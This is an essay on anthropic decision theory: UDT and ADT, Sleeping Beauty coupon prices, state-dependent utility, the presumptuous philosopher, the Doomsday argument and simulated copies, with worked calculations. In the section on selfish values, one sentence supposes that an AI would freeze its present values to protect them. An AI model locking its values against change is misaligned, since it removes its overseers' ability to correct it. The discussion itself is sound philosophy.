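Dai suggested that the choice of power might affect where life is found. With a different power, different worlds would carry most of the weight, and those worlds might not have the right properties for sentient beings to evolve. The Ebborians would still exist somewhere, but in worlds with so little weight that it would be almost impossible to find them. He then imagined a fifth dimension with a coordinate c, where things at c are real in proportion to their thickness raised to the power c, so that every power applies somewhere. If only the square favours worlds that can support life, nearly all sentient life is at c = 2.

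A reasoner who knows only that she is sentient, and who treats herself as a random sentient being, should therefore expect to be at c = 2. If she uses SIA, she doesn't need the fifth dimension. She can treat the different powers as different possible worlds, and should expect to be in one governed by the square because those worlds have the most observers.

An updateless agent reaches the same behaviour without the expectation. In Dai's description it cares equally about every coordinate, but it acts as if it cared mostly about c = 2, because that is where its decisions can create the most value. Dai gave no numbers, so suppose there are just three coordinates with equal measure, and that some act would help one being at c = 1, ninety-eight at c = 2 and one at c = 3. The effective weight of c = 2 is then 98%, although its measure is only a third. (The equal measures are part of Dai's example.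 UDT itself does not require them.)

One reader remarked that decision-making has no obvious connection with sentience, except that an agent may have preferences about sentient beings. Dai agreed, and counted this in favour of UDT. An agent using standard anthropic reasoning must know which beings are sentient to work out where it should expect to be, while UDT requires it to know only what it can affect and how much it values the results. Dai said this was his original reason for considering UDT.

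The two approaches can also give different results. Suppose nearly all sentient beings were at c = 2 and the agent's choices could not affect them, but could help a few beings at c = 3. A reasoner who used SIA would still expect to be at c = 2, whereas the updateless agent would act as if it were at c = 3.

It may seem odd to say an agent cares equally about every coordinate if it always acts as if only one mattered. Another reader, defending philosophers' attempts to prove the squaring rule, quoted an argument that could support this objection. In it, a man says he wants to date someone with a prime number of atoms in her body. He can do nothing to bring that about, so he has to choose partners on some other basis, and arguably that basis is what he really wants.

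But the equal concern of Dai's agent can affect what it does when its opportunities change. If it found a new way to help many beings at c = 3, it would start helping them, whereas an agent that cared only about c = 2 would not, even if the two had behaved alike until then.

### Could the weights be probabilities after all?

In an online exchange with Dai, the AI researcher Richard Ngo was struck by a coincidence. ADT seemed to him to tell people to act as if they would end up in unusually important places, and people alive today do seem to be in one. Dai doubted that this was the right way to read ADT. He advised, "Don't think about indexical probabilities or subjective anticipation", and recommended considering only the measures of the things that one's algorithm can influence.

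Ngo replied with an idea that he said might well be nonsense. Suppose someone offers two copies, A and B, the same bet on whether they are A. They could assign a measure to each copy, work out the value of extra money to each, and maximize the weighted total. Or they could declare that their probability of being each copy is proportional to the value of extra money to that copy, and maximize expected money. Ngo thought the second method felt "super weird and unjustified", but it has the merit of "predicting" that people will find themselves where money is especially valuable, as he thought they do.

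As Ngo stated it, the second method gives the same bets as the first only if the copies have equal measure. If the woman with the ticket went by the value of money alone, she would give B a probability of 50/51, or 98%, and pay too much. The probability has to be proportional to measure times value, which makes it the effective weight.

Dai's main objection was that such a probability would depend on the bet. Money is worth more in some places and time in others, and it is unclear which should determine the probability of being at a location. He called the idea a non-starter, then considered whether the probability might change with each decision the agent considered. But it was then unclear what the probability would be for someone who was only thinking about a philosophical problem, with nothing to decide. The last row of the table shows the same difficulty, since with nothing at stake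 the formula requires dividing zero by zero.

Ngo asked why the probability shouldn't depend on the bet, given that it can depend on anything else the agent observes. If blue carpets are twice as likely in one world as in another, seeing one should change the agent's odds. Perhaps hearing that a bet is in money should change them similarly.

This comparison fails because a blue carpet is evidence of location only if blue carpets are more common in one place than another. Even if offers to bet in money were equally common at A and at B, the woman would still pay 85p for her ticket. If she received offers in pounds and in hours at the same moment, she should pay up to 85p for one ticket and spend up to 0.18 of an hour on the other, although she has the same news when she considers each. If the news had given her a new credence in being at B, she would have to use that one credence for both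 bets.

She would also do badly if she came to believe the 85% but still valued money as before. She would count the stakes twice, once in the probability and once in the value of a pound, and would be willing to pay more than 99p for the ticket. Buying it at 99p loses her 0.89 at A and gains her 0.05 at B, using the original measures and stakes.

Ngo offered the idea as the only way he could see to reconcile UDT with any expectation about what one will experience, but said he could not justify it on intuitive grounds. Dai thought it was incomplete even for that purpose, since people also want to know what they will see next, given what they see now.

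This leaves a rule about action. An agent deciding about pounds will choose correctly if it maximizes the average number of pounds under its effective weights, provided the effects are additive. If it is deciding about hours, it has to work out new weights. The calculation gives it no reason to be surprised if it turns out to be at A, since the woman is there in nine cases out of ten on the original measures.

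### Why choices reveal only the product

Economists have long studied the onlooker's mistake about the woman's ticket as part of the problem of state-dependent utility. A *state* is one of the ways things might turn out, and utility depends on the state if the same prize is worth more in some states than in others. The problem threatens the influential idea, expressed by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti in 1937, that the conditions under which someone would bet on an event reveal the probability they give it. The statistician Leonard Savage later proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if maximizing expected utility, with a single probability distribution and a utility function that is the same in every state.

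Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, uses an example from a letter Robert Aumann wrote to Savage to show what goes wrong. Mrs Smith needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Suppose her husband is a surgeon who knows the procedure, and she wants his honest opinion of her chances before she decides whether to have the operation. She asks a decision theorist to work out his opinion from the bets he is willing to make. He thinks the two outcomes are equally likely.

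If Mr Smith would enjoy everything half as much after his wife's death, he will pay up to two thirds of a pound for a ticket that pays £1 if she lives. The decision theorist will report a 2/3 chance of success. If he would be too devastated to care about money at all, he will pay anything up to the full pound, and the decision theorist will report that he is certain the operation will succeed. Mrs Smith could then agree to an operation that her husband thinks has an even chance of killing her.

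In neither case do his bets look irrational. They satisfy all of Savage's axioms, so the decision theorist has no warning that anything is wrong. (If losing his wife would instead make him more cautious about risk, he could rank the same two events one way when betting for large prizes and the other way for small ones, and the decision theorist would notice.)

Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the general construction. Suppose a person's choices fit a probability distribution p and a utility function u, with no state at probability zero. Take any other distribution q that also gives every state a positive probability, and multiply the utilities in each state s by p(s)/q(s). Then

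q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] × u = p(s) × u.

Every option has the same expected utility as before, so the person makes the same choices. In standard models, only the products of the probabilities and the scales of utility matter to decisions (Drèze, 2018, *Subjective Expected Utility with State-Dependent but Action/Observation-Independent Preferences*).

The woman with the ticket would make exactly the same bets in pounds under any of these descriptions:

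| Measure of A | Measure of B | Value of £1 at B, if it is worth 1 at A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 550 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 50 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 5.6 |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 1 |

Watching her bet in hours as well would not settle which description is right. Together, the two kinds of bet would show that a pound is worth one hour to her at A and 25 hours at B. But every row is consistent with that if the value of an hour at B changes in proportion to the value of a pound there.

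The last row of this table saves part of Ngo's proposal, because the agent's bets are consistent with a fixed credence of 85% in being at B. On that description, an hour must be worth only a twenty-fifth as much to her at B as at A. But if we start from her bets in hours, we can equally well fix the credence at 18%, and then a pound must be worth 25 times as much to her at B as at A.

Baccelli makes a similar point with two currencies. Suppose they trade one for one if some event happens, but a unit of the second buys two of the first if it doesn't. Someone whose bets in the first currency suggest that the event has a 1/2 chance will bet in the second as if it had a 1/3 chance. The probability an onlooker infers therefore depends on which currency the onlooker counts in.

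To separate belief from value, the onlooker would need a prize that is worth the same in every state. Matolcsi (2026) looks for one in *Probabilities are not the right concept*. Money is unsuitable because ten dollars is worth little during hyperinflation. It is also unsuitable for a bet on whether alien civilizations exist, because their number affects how much of the universe humanity can expect to shape, and so how much good a utilitarian could do by spending a dollar on the long-term future.

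Matolcsi's best candidate is a happy planet that appears too far away for events on Earth to affect it. Someone who is indifferent between getting the planet if hyperinflation occurs and getting it with a random 10% chance assigns hyperinflation a 10% probability. This works for ordinary questions but may fail for the question about aliens, because one more happy planet might add less value to a universe already full of them. For questions this confusing, Matolcsi prefers to ask exactly which bet or action is under consideration.

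Even where the planet works, the onlooker has to know that the person values it equally in every state, and cannot learn this from the bets. In his earlier paper, Baccelli concludes that any complete solution needs information about preferences beyond actual choices, such as what a person would prefer in a hypothetical situation. Mrs Smith might find it simplest to ask her husband what he thinks.

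Other theorists have held that choices can reveal a person's beliefs only if the person can influence which state occurs, as Mr Smith could if he were able to pay for better care during the operation. Baccelli argues in his later paper that such influence is not always necessary, and that theories of choice other than expected utility are less exposed to the problem. An updateless agent does maximize expected utility, so someone who sees only its bets cannot recover its measure. The agent may have started with separate figures for measure and stakes, but it would choose the same policy if it halved a location's measure and doubled the stakes there.

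### Where the effective weights stop working

A place can be very important even if the agent's choice makes no difference there, so the place where its choices matter most is not always the most important one, although Ngo first described ADT as acting as if one were somewhere important. Suppose a man cannot tell whether he is voting in a national election that one side is certain to win by millions of votes, or for the treasurer of a chess club whose members are evenly divided. The national election matters far more to him, but his vote cannot change its result, which is therefore part of the constant that dropped out of the score. The national election's effective weight is zero, so he should decide how to vote as if he were at the chess club.

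The weights can also fall outside the range of probabilities if the same thing does good in one place and harm in another. Suppose each pound the woman receives at B makes her illness worse, so that its value there is −50. The products of measure and stakes are then 0.9 at A and −5 at B, and rescaling them to sum to one gives weights of −0.22 and 1.22. The agent can still use the original score, but no credences about location, combined with a liking for pounds, would reproduce its choices.

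A location's stakes may change with the policy, even where every effect is good. Suppose the woman needs only £10 for medicine at B, and any money beyond this is worth 1 per pound, as it is at A. If tickets cost 80p each, she should buy fifty, which net her exactly £10 at B. She should not buy a fifty-first, because the effective weight of B then falls from 0.85 to 0.10.

The effects at different locations may also interact, as they did for the driver who could not tell his two junctions apart. Suppose two copies of a courier, in the same world, can each try to bring medicine to the same patient. The patient needs only one dose. The copy at A would succeed with probability 0.9 and the copy at B with probability 0.3, independently of each other, but neither can tell which copy she is. Count the patient's recovery as worth 1, and suppose each attempt costs 0.5. If each copy makes the attempt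 with probability p, the value of the policy is

1 − (1 − 0.9p)(1 − 0.3p) − p = 0.2p − 0.27p².

When p is close to zero, each copy can assume that the other will stay at home. A little more effort then does three times as much good at A as at B, so B's effective weight for the patient's recovery is 25%. When both copies always try, the copy at B helps only if the copy at A has failed, and B's weight is below 5%.

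A courier who worked out the stakes at p = 0 and treated them as fixed would expect two attempts to bring a benefit of 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 at a cost of 1, so she would always try. But the patient cannot recover twice, so the true benefit is only 0.93, and always trying does worse than staying at home. The best policy is to try with a probability of about 0.37. She can find it by comparing the scores of whole policies, but not by first working out where she probably is or where she matters most.

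## Do worlds with more copies of the agent count for more?

The woman with the ticket had one location in each of her two situations. Sleeping Beauty wakes once in the heads world and twice in the tails world, so she can't work out her stakes until she knows whether a pound gained on each of two days counts twice. Armstrong argues in ADT that this depends on what she values. He works this out by asking what she should pay for a bet.

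### The price of a coupon

Each time Beauty wakes, a machine offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. An extra pound is always worth the same to her, however many she has. (Armstrong has the machine create and destroy the money, because a Beauty who cared about everyone would otherwise have to count the seller's profits too.)

In *Anthropic decision theory I*, Armstrong (2011) gives a motto to each kind of agent he compares. The selfish agent's is "Give me that chocolate bar". A selfless agent ("Save the rainforests") cares about the state of the world and not about anyone's welfare, including her own. A total utilitarian ("Every happy child is a gift to the world") adds up everyone's welfare, and an average utilitarian ("We must increase per capita GDP") divides that sum by the number of people.

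Suppose Beauty is selfless and will give any winnings to the rainforests. On Sunday she considers a policy of paying x pounds for the coupon whenever she wakes. If the coin lands heads, she buys one worthless coupon and the rainforests lose x. If it lands tails, she buys two winning coupons and they gain 2(1 − x). The policy is worth

½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 1.5x,

which is positive at any price below £2/3, or about 67p. At 60p, for example, the rainforests gain an average of 10p per experiment.

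A total utilitarian has the same limit, because on tails two wakings each gain 1 − x and she adds their gains. She doesn't have to care about everyone, as long as she values a gain equally whichever of her own wakings receives it.

Now suppose that Beauty counts her two wakings on tails as two people and cares about how well they do on average. Both gain 1 − x, so the average gain is also 1 − x, and the policy is worth

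½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x.

She should pay no more than 50p.

The difference comes from the effective weights. All three wakings have a measure of 1/2, and a pound is worth 1 at each of them to a selfless or total utilitarian Beauty. For an average utilitarian Beauty, a pound at one of the two tails wakings raises the average by only 1/2.

| What Beauty values | Weight of heads, Monday | Weight of tails, Monday | Weight of tails, Tuesday | Most she would pay |
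|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cause, or total welfare | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | £0.67 |
| Average welfare of her wakings | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | £0.50 |

These are the numbers that SIA and SSA give as credences, although both Beauties used a probability of 1/2 for tails.

### Three principles

Beauty made these calculations on Sunday, and she needs a reason to act on them when she wakes. Armstrong bases one on a principle he calls *anthropic diachronic consistency*. Under this principle, an agent can commit herself to a future decision unless her later self will have forgotten the commitment or will have different preferences. She might leave money in escrow, make a public promise, or decide to be someone who sticks to her plans. Beauty remembers Sunday at every waking, so on Sunday she can commit herself for both Monday and Tuesday. On Monday she could not commit herself for Tuesday, because the drug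 would make her forget the commitment. In the standard Sleeping Beauty problem, this principle is enough to justify acting on the Sunday calculations in the selfless, total and average cases.

It is not enough for the incubator, where nobody exists before the toss to make a commitment. Armstrong adds a principle of *irrelevant outside details*, under which identical agents who face identical choices, with the same consequences and probabilities, should decide the same way, however they came to be in that position. The people in the incubator should therefore choose as if they were copies of an earlier Beauty who had made a plan for them. To support this, he imagines that Beauty takes a second drug that makes her forget everything before Monday. Someone then offers to sell her those memories back just long enough to decide about the coupon. It seems she shouldn't pay, because nothing in them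 would help her decide.

Selfish agents need a third principle, because two selfish copies want different things and a commitment made by one person no longer binds them both. Under *irrelevant inside details*, agents should make the same choices in two situations if the same combinations of choices are possible in both and each combination is worth the same to every agent. Since the copies are identical, the combination in which one buys and the other refuses is impossible.

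A causal decision theorist could object that this tacitly relies on evidential reasoning, because neither copy causes the other to buy. Armstrong replies that any agent would want others, including her own future copies, to follow the principle, so selfish agents can treat it as a deal that benefits them all. He lists the principle last because he finds it the least intuitive of the three.

### Two ways of being selfish

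Even a selfish agent has to care about some future version of herself, or she would have no reason to plan. Armstrong found it harder to say which versions she cares about than to define altruism. In his example, the two people the incubator might create are identical except for their names, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. If the coin lands tails, both exist; if it lands heads, only one does, and she is equally likely to be either.

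A *physically selfish* Sleeping Beauty cares only about Sleeping Beauty. She doesn't care what Snow White gains or loses, even if only Snow White exists. A *psychologically selfish* Sleeping Beauty also ignores Snow White when both exist, but when only one of them exists, she cares about that one, because their minds are the same. The table shows what a policy of paying x is worth to Sleeping Beauty in each case.

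| World | Probability | Total utilitarian | Average utilitarian | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Most she would pay | | £0.67 | £0.50 | £0.67 | £0.50 |

The psychologically selfish agent has the same utilities as the average utilitarian, so by the third principle she makes the same choices. The physically selfish agent's expected utility is ½ − ¾x, exactly half the total utilitarian's, so those two also choose alike. The factor of two matters, however, for an agent with mixed motives. An agent who weights total and average welfare equally would pay up to 60p, whereas one who weights physical selfishness and average welfare equally would pay up to 57p.

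The two selfish columns differ only in the entry for the world where Snow White exists alone and wastes her money. Few people who think of themselves as selfish will have an opinion about that entry. Armstrong thinks we should start from an agent's preferences and work towards a useful concept of identity, rather than fill in the entry by first deciding what makes someone the same person over time.

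In an earlier version of his theory, Armstrong had said that selfish agents should pay only 50p. The LessWrong user Beluga disagreed in *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, using an argument about gnomes. Suppose a gnome already sits in each of the two cells before the incubator tosses its coin, and takes on the goals of any human who appears beside it. A gnome does not know which cell it is in. There is a 1/4 chance that nobody will appear, a 1/4 chance that someone will appear after heads, and a 1/2 chance that someone will appear after tails. If the human is selfish, the gnome values the advice "pay x" at

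¼ × 0 + ¼ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − ¾x,

so it recommends paying up to 67p. The gnome exists whichever way the coin lands, so nothing about its problem is anthropic, and Beluga saw no reason for the human to ignore its advice. The formula is the same as for the physically selfish agent in Armstrong's 2017 table. The gnome is indifferent to what happens if nobody appears in its cell, just as the physically selfish agent is indifferent to a world she is not in. Someone who is psychologically selfish can reject the advice for that reason.

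The gnomes also show how a total utilitarian can go wrong. Suppose a gnome sees a human, updates to a 2/3 probability of tails, and then doubles the gain on tails because the other gnome will be giving the same advice to a second human. It calculates ⅓ × (−x) + ⅔ × 2(1 − x) and recommends paying up to 80p. At 75p, however, the humans lose an average of 12.5p per experiment. The gnome has counted the second human twice, once when it updated and again when it doubled the gain. It has also left out the gnome in the empty cell, who would care about money lost next door if it were also a total utilitarian. A reader of Beluga's post worked out that 80p would be right for someone who cared about the total only in worlds where she existed.

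### Adding bystanders

An average utilitarian may care about people who have nothing to do with the experiment. Suppose there are n of them, and they exist however the coin lands. On heads, the population is 1 + n and a policy of paying x lowers the average by x/(1 + n). On tails, the population is 2 + n and the policy raises the average by 2(1 − x)/(2 + n). Beauty breaks even when these are equal, which happens at

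x = (2 + 2n)/(4 + 3n).

| Bystanders she cares about | Most she would pay |
|---|---|
| 0 | £0.50 |
| 1 | £0.57 |
| 10 | £0.65 |
| 100 | £0.66 |

With many bystanders, one more person hardly changes the population, so an average utilitarian Beauty divides by nearly the same number either way, and her limit approaches the total utilitarian's 67p. If she cares about the billions of people alive, she would bet almost exactly as a total utilitarian does. Her limit is 50p only if nobody else exists or she leaves everyone else out of her average.

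Armstrong points out that SSA has a similar problem with its reference class. Suppose a believer in SSA includes the n bystanders in her reference class, then finds that she is one of the Beauties. The chance of this was 1/(1 + n) on heads and 2/(2 + n) on tails, so her credence in tails is (2 + 2n)/(4 + 3n), which equals the average utilitarian's price.

It is easier to see why Beauty's bets should depend on whom she cares about than why her credence should depend on whom she counts. Average utilitarianism still gives an odd result, because the price she should pay for a bet depends on people the bet cannot affect, but moral philosophers already knew that the theory had this kind of problem.

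### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom devised the Presumptuous Philosopher as an objection to SIA. In Armstrong's version, physicists have narrowed the possibilities to two theories that fit the evidence equally well. Under one theory, the universe contains a trillion observers, and under the other, a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between them when a philosopher who believes in SIA tells them the experiment is unnecessary. He is almost certain that the larger universe is real because it has so many more observers, and he would remain confident even if the experiment strongly favored the smaller one.

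Armstrong notes that the number of observers doesn't matter in itself. If each universe contained exactly one such philosopher, SIA would give him even odds, because the larger universe has a trillion trillion times more observers but each is a trillion trillion times less likely to be him. So Armstrong supposes that the smaller universe contains one such philosopher and the larger contains a trillion trillion, and asks how each philosopher would bet.

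A total utilitarian philosopher should accept odds of a trillion trillion to one on the larger universe, because if that universe is the real one, a trillion trillion philosophers win the same bet. Armstrong finds this no stranger than any other case in which maximizing expected utility lets a huge gain outweigh a tiny probability, though many people find those cases strange too. The philosopher doesn't need to be sure which theory is true, since his prior is still 1/2 for each.

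According to Armstrong, a selfish philosopher bets at even odds, since he gets only his own winnings however many others win. But by Armstrong's own table, this is true only of a psychologically selfish philosopher. A physically selfish philosopher would hardly ever exist in the smaller universe, so he has almost nothing to lose there and should bet at the same extreme odds as the total utilitarian. Beluga recognised that the argument from the gnomes leads to this result but didn't think it was a strong objection to the argument.

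If some of the philosophers are selfish and others are altruistic, an altruist should count only the other altruists' bets as following from his own decision, because the selfish philosophers want something different and would bet differently.

In *Torture vs dust vs the presumptuous philosopher*, Dai raises the stakes of the philosopher's decision. Suppose the experiment costs one dollar. If the physicists skip it and wrongly assume the theory with more observers, they will build a power plant that explodes and kills someone. The larger universe has a trillion times as many places where someone makes this decision. With equal priors, a policy of skipping the experiment therefore saves a trillion dollars for every life lost. A total utilitarian who would spend up to $10 million to save a life should skip it.

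Dai noticed that this resembles Yudkowsky's question of whether it would be worse for one person to be tortured or for a vast number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye. Someone who thinks no number of tiny harms can outweigh a terrible one will want the physicists to run the experiment, whatever they think of SIA. One reader suggested replacing the torture with more dust specks, so that everyone chooses between getting one speck if the universe is large and getting a hundred if it is small. A total utilitarian should choose the hundred specks in the small universe, and someone who still prefers the single speck must have another reason for giving the large universe less weight.

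Another reader did not want to give it extra weight. He cared only about whichever universe was real, so he would pay the dollar, and he concluded that he must implicitly reject SIA.

Both approaches can fail if there is no limit to how large the universe might be. Suppose there is an endless list of theories, each half as probable as the one before but with a trillion times as many observers. SIA's weights then add up to infinity, so SIA cannot turn them into probabilities. Armstrong points out that ADT still works if the agent's utility is bounded, meaning there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. This doesn't help a total utilitarian who thinks every extra happy person adds the same amount of value, because the terms in her expected utility also grow without limit.

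### The Doomsday argument

The Doomsday argument uses SSA to conclude that humanity will probably die out sooner than the ordinary evidence suggests. Suppose there will be 100 humans in all if humanity dies out early and 1,000 if it survives, and each outcome has a prior probability of 1/2. A woman knows that she is among the first 100. If she uses SSA and counts all humans in her reference class, the probability of being among the first 100 is 1 if there are only 100 humans and 1/10 if there are 1,000. Her credence in survival therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/11.

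Armstrong turns this into a choice between two coupons. One pays £1 if humanity survives. The other pays £1 if some unrelated event occurs, which also has a probability of 1/2. An average utilitarian divides each pound by the number of humans who will ever live:

- The survival coupon pays only when there are 1,000 humans, so it is worth ½ × 1/1,000 = 0.0005.
- The unrelated coupon is equally likely to pay in either world, so it is worth ½ × (½ × 1/1,000 + ½ × 1/100) = 0.00275.

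She should choose the unrelated coupon, which is worth five and a half times as much to her as the survival coupon. The woman who uses SSA would value the coupons in the same ratio, because 1/2 is five and a half times 1/11. With a surviving population of 10,000, the ratio would be about fifty to one.

The average utilitarian puts the chance of survival at 1/2 throughout, even though her choice looks pessimistic. She prefers to receive money in a small population because it raises the average by more there. A total utilitarian would be indifferent between the coupons. Armstrong concludes that the apparent fear of doom is just a quirk of average utilitarianism and gives no reason to think extinction more likely than the ordinary evidence suggests. This answers the Doomsday argument as a guide to action, but someone who accepts SSA as a rule for belief will still think extinction likely, and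 ADT does not show that she is wrong.

### When the agents are not identical

So far the copies have been certain to choose alike. Armstrong extends the theory to agents who differ by defining a *linking*, a restriction on the combinations of decisions that two agents could reach. A linking is *self-confirming* if agents who both believe it make decisions that fit it. For identical agents, "We will both decide the same way" is self-confirming, but "We will decide in opposite ways" is not, because they would still reason alike and reach the same decision if they believed it. An ADT agent accepts a self-confirming linking with any other agent who would do the same, then maximizes expected utility on that assumption, using the ordinary probabilities of the worlds.

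Armstrong explains why an agent might want to be like this by imagining a magical brand that compels anyone who bears it to cooperate with everyone else who does. A causal decision theorist who met the other agents only now would see no reason to take the brand. But if the agents had a common ancestor who cared about them all, the ancestor would want every one of them to take it. No such brands exist, but agents who can commit in advance can get the same benefits.

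His example uses the coupon again. The Beauties are selfless, but each has an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to value it at 5p more than its face value, so they may disagree about whether it is worth buying. At prices below 67p both would want the policy of buying, and above 72p neither would, so outside this range they can safely assume they will decide alike.

At 68p, the two Beauties cannot both assume that they will decide alike. If they did, a Beauty who liked the colour would buy and one who didn't would refuse, so the assumption would be false whenever their tastes differed. Without the assumption, each has to judge her own purchase alone. Even a Beauty who likes the colour then expects to lose 13p by buying, because she counts one winning coupon on tails instead of two. Both therefore refuse, and they decide alike only because neither assumed that they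 would.

Different agents may also have several self-confirming linkings to choose from, each better for a different agent, and they then need to bargain if they disagree about which to accept. Identical agents avoid this, since neither can expect to gain at the other's expense by following a strategy they share. For everyone else, Armstrong says that ADT is incomplete until someone adds a fair or agreed method of dividing the gains, and he does not propose one. Even the two Beauties could disagree, since one who likes the colour might prefer a linking that allows more purchases, and it is unclear whether they should choose a linking before or after finding out what they like. Armstrong also leaves aside linkings that are only likely to hold, although most agents who are not copies would have to rely on these.

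### Are selfish values stable?

Dai thinks that selfishness fits badly with updateless choice, and gives an example in the discussion under *Where do selfish values come from?*. A machine is about to copy an egoist, and one of the copies will then choose between one unit of pleasure for himself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist expects to become both copies, so he wants the one who chooses to pick the two units. But if that copy is also an egoist, he will take the one unit for himself. The original therefore has a reason to turn himself into another kind of agent before the machine starts.

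A psychologically selfish woman in the incubator has a similar problem. Suppose that the first person created always goes in Room 1, and that she is planning how much to pay for a coupon that pays £1 on heads if she learns that she is in that room. She should plan to pay up to 67p, because if the coin landed tails there is only an even chance that she is the one in Room 1 who loses the money. Once she learns that she is in Room 1, any loss on tails is certain to be hers. If she then chooses afresh by the ordinary odds on the coin, she will pay only up to 50p, because the news has changed what she wants as well as what she knows.

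In the post itself, Dai considers three ways to build a selfish agent. The first agent values only its own perceptions, such as the pleasure it feels. The second starts out caring about everyone, then stops caring about anyone who has not seen what it has seen. Both would want to change themselves if they could. The third is stable. Its fixed utility function contains a detailed description of one individual, who happens to be the agent, and it would keep favouring that individual whatever it learned. An updateless agent can be selfish in this third way, but humans are not born with such descriptions in their brains.

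One reader replied that a brain does not need a description if it can point to itself. He compared this to a number that gives the location of data on a computer's disk. If the number is copied to another computer, it refers to different data. This explains how a brain could be selfish without a description, but it doesn't remove the conflict, since once the egoist is copied, each copy would point to himself.

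Dai was unsure what a person with unstable selfish values should do about them. An AI that had gradually stopped caring about others would freeze its present values, because it would judge that to be the best way to promote them. A person might instead decide that she had been wrong to let observations change her values, and return to her earlier ones. If she went all the way back, she would no longer be selfish. Armstrong also thinks that selfishness is not a stable concept, and that agents who can change their definition of it will want to.

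This limits what we can learn from the two selfish columns in his table. Their prices are right for agents who have those preferences and keep them. But ordinary selfish people are probably more like Dai's egoist, and an updateless agent must decide whose welfare "mine" refers to before it can adopt their values.

### Solved, or moved into ethics?

Discussing the Presumptuous Philosopher, Dai wrote that UDT "converts anthropic reasoning problems into ethical problems". This can help explain why people disagree. Armstrong suggests that readers tend to assume Beauty cares about all her wakings but the philosopher cares only about himself, which may be why the larger bet seems reasonable in her case and absurd in his.

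Dai hoped that intuitions about ethics might help with anthropics, or the other way round. Anyone who is confident of SIA, for instance, would have a reason to count every copy in full. One reader warned that a bad intuition about one subject could then spread to the other. Another objected that this gets the order wrong, because we should base our morality on our beliefs about the world.

People can also agree about ethics and still disagree about Beauty's credence. Two total utilitarians who followed ADT would both pay up to 67p for the coupon, even if one thought the chance of heads was 1/2 and the other thought it was 1/3. They would make the same decision without resolving their disagreement, which Dai came to find unsatisfying. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he writes that treating approaches to anthropic reasoning as preferences "seems to sidestep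 the problem", and asks where the preferences come from. Most people have never considered whether they want to add or average over copies of themselves, and if asked, they may well consult their intuitions about which copy they would expect to be.

*UDT can learn anthropic probabilities* (2018) offers a way to choose between SIA and SSA based on experience. Suppose a machine has a 1 in 11 chance of turning you into a hundred copies tomorrow, and otherwise does nothing. You can choose to receive either a dollar for each copy if the copying happens or a single dollar if it doesn't. The odds that you will find you were copied are ten to one in favor under SIA and ten to one against under SSA. Everyone who exists at the end of a round plays again and remembers the earlier rounds.

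An updateless agent might value each copy's welfare by the average of its SSA and SIA weights. Each round with copying multiplies the ratio of a copy's SIA weight to its SSA weight by ten, and each round without copying divides it by ten. If a copy remembers five rounds with copying and three without, its SIA weight is therefore a hundred times its SSA weight. Its next decision mostly affects descendants that matter because of their SIA weight, so it bets on copying. A copy that remembers three rounds with copying and five without bets against it. Each copy behaves as if it had learned whether SSA or SIA was true, and the post suggests that our own experience may already favour one of them.

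The agent learns in this way only because it started with a mixture of the two weightings. An agent that started by caring about total welfare would bet on copying whatever its history. Even with the mixture, copies with opposite records coexist, so some would become confident of SIA and others of SSA. The post accepts that a neutral observer could not tell what they had learned. Dai's question therefore also applies to the starting mixture, because nothing in the game explains why an agent should start by caring about its copies in those proportions.

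## What should it do if it may be simulated, or seems to live at a crucial time?

How to count copies matters most to an agent that might have a huge number of them. If advanced civilisations run detailed computer simulations of their past, someone alive today could have many simulated copies who all believe they live on the original Earth.

Bostrom argued in 2003 that if simulated people greatly outnumber unsimulated ones, we are probably simulated ourselves. As Carlsmith (2022) puts it in *A Stranger Priority?*, we should be confident that at least one of these is true: simulated beings of certain types do not greatly outnumber unsimulated ones, or we are simulated. In *Summary: Simulation expectation*, Riley Harris notes that the argument can be no stronger than our belief that simulated people are more numerous. But producing them might take very little effort. Earth catches a tiny fraction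 of the light of one star, so a civilisation that used the output of many stars could perhaps create more simulated people than have ever lived, using only a billionth of its resources.

### A thousand copies and one original

Suppose an engineer and 1,000 simulated copies of her each have to set a switch. One setting is right on the original Earth and the other is right in a simulation, but none of them can tell whether she is in a simulation. The right setting does 1,000,000 units of good on the original Earth, because the effects last for millions of years. In each simulation, the right setting does 1 unit of good, because the simulation will soon end.

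If the engineer thinks she is equally likely to be any of the 1,001, she is 99.9% sure that she is simulated. But her policy fixes all 1,001 switches. The setting that suits the original gains 1,000,000 in total and the one that suits the copies gains 1,000, so she should choose as if she were the original, who has about 99.9% of the effective weight. (It makes no difference whether she adds up the good or averages it over her copies, since they are all in the same world.)

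| Simulated copies | Chance of being the original, if all are equally likely | Effective weight of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 91% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 50% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.00001% | 9% |

The advice reverses at a million copies, where the number of copies equals the ratio of the stakes.

An engineer who updates would set the switch the same way. She would multiply a chance of 1/1,001 by 1,000,000 and a chance of 1,000/1,001 by 1, which gives the same ratio of a thousand to one. Brian Tomasik quotes similar advice from Michael Vassar in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016). If you think you are Napoleon, and everyone else who thinks so is in a mental institution, you should still act like Napoleon, because if you are right your actions matter a lot. This advice is good only if the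 others do little harm by following it. If the original's setting did 2,000 units of damage in each simulation, the engineer's thousand copies would together lose 2,000,000, and she should choose the other setting.

The original's choice may also affect how many copies there are. If it leads to human extinction, her descendants will never run the simulations. She therefore cannot treat the number of copies as fixed and has to compare whole histories, including how good or bad the simulated lives would be.

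### Can it stop worrying about being simulated?

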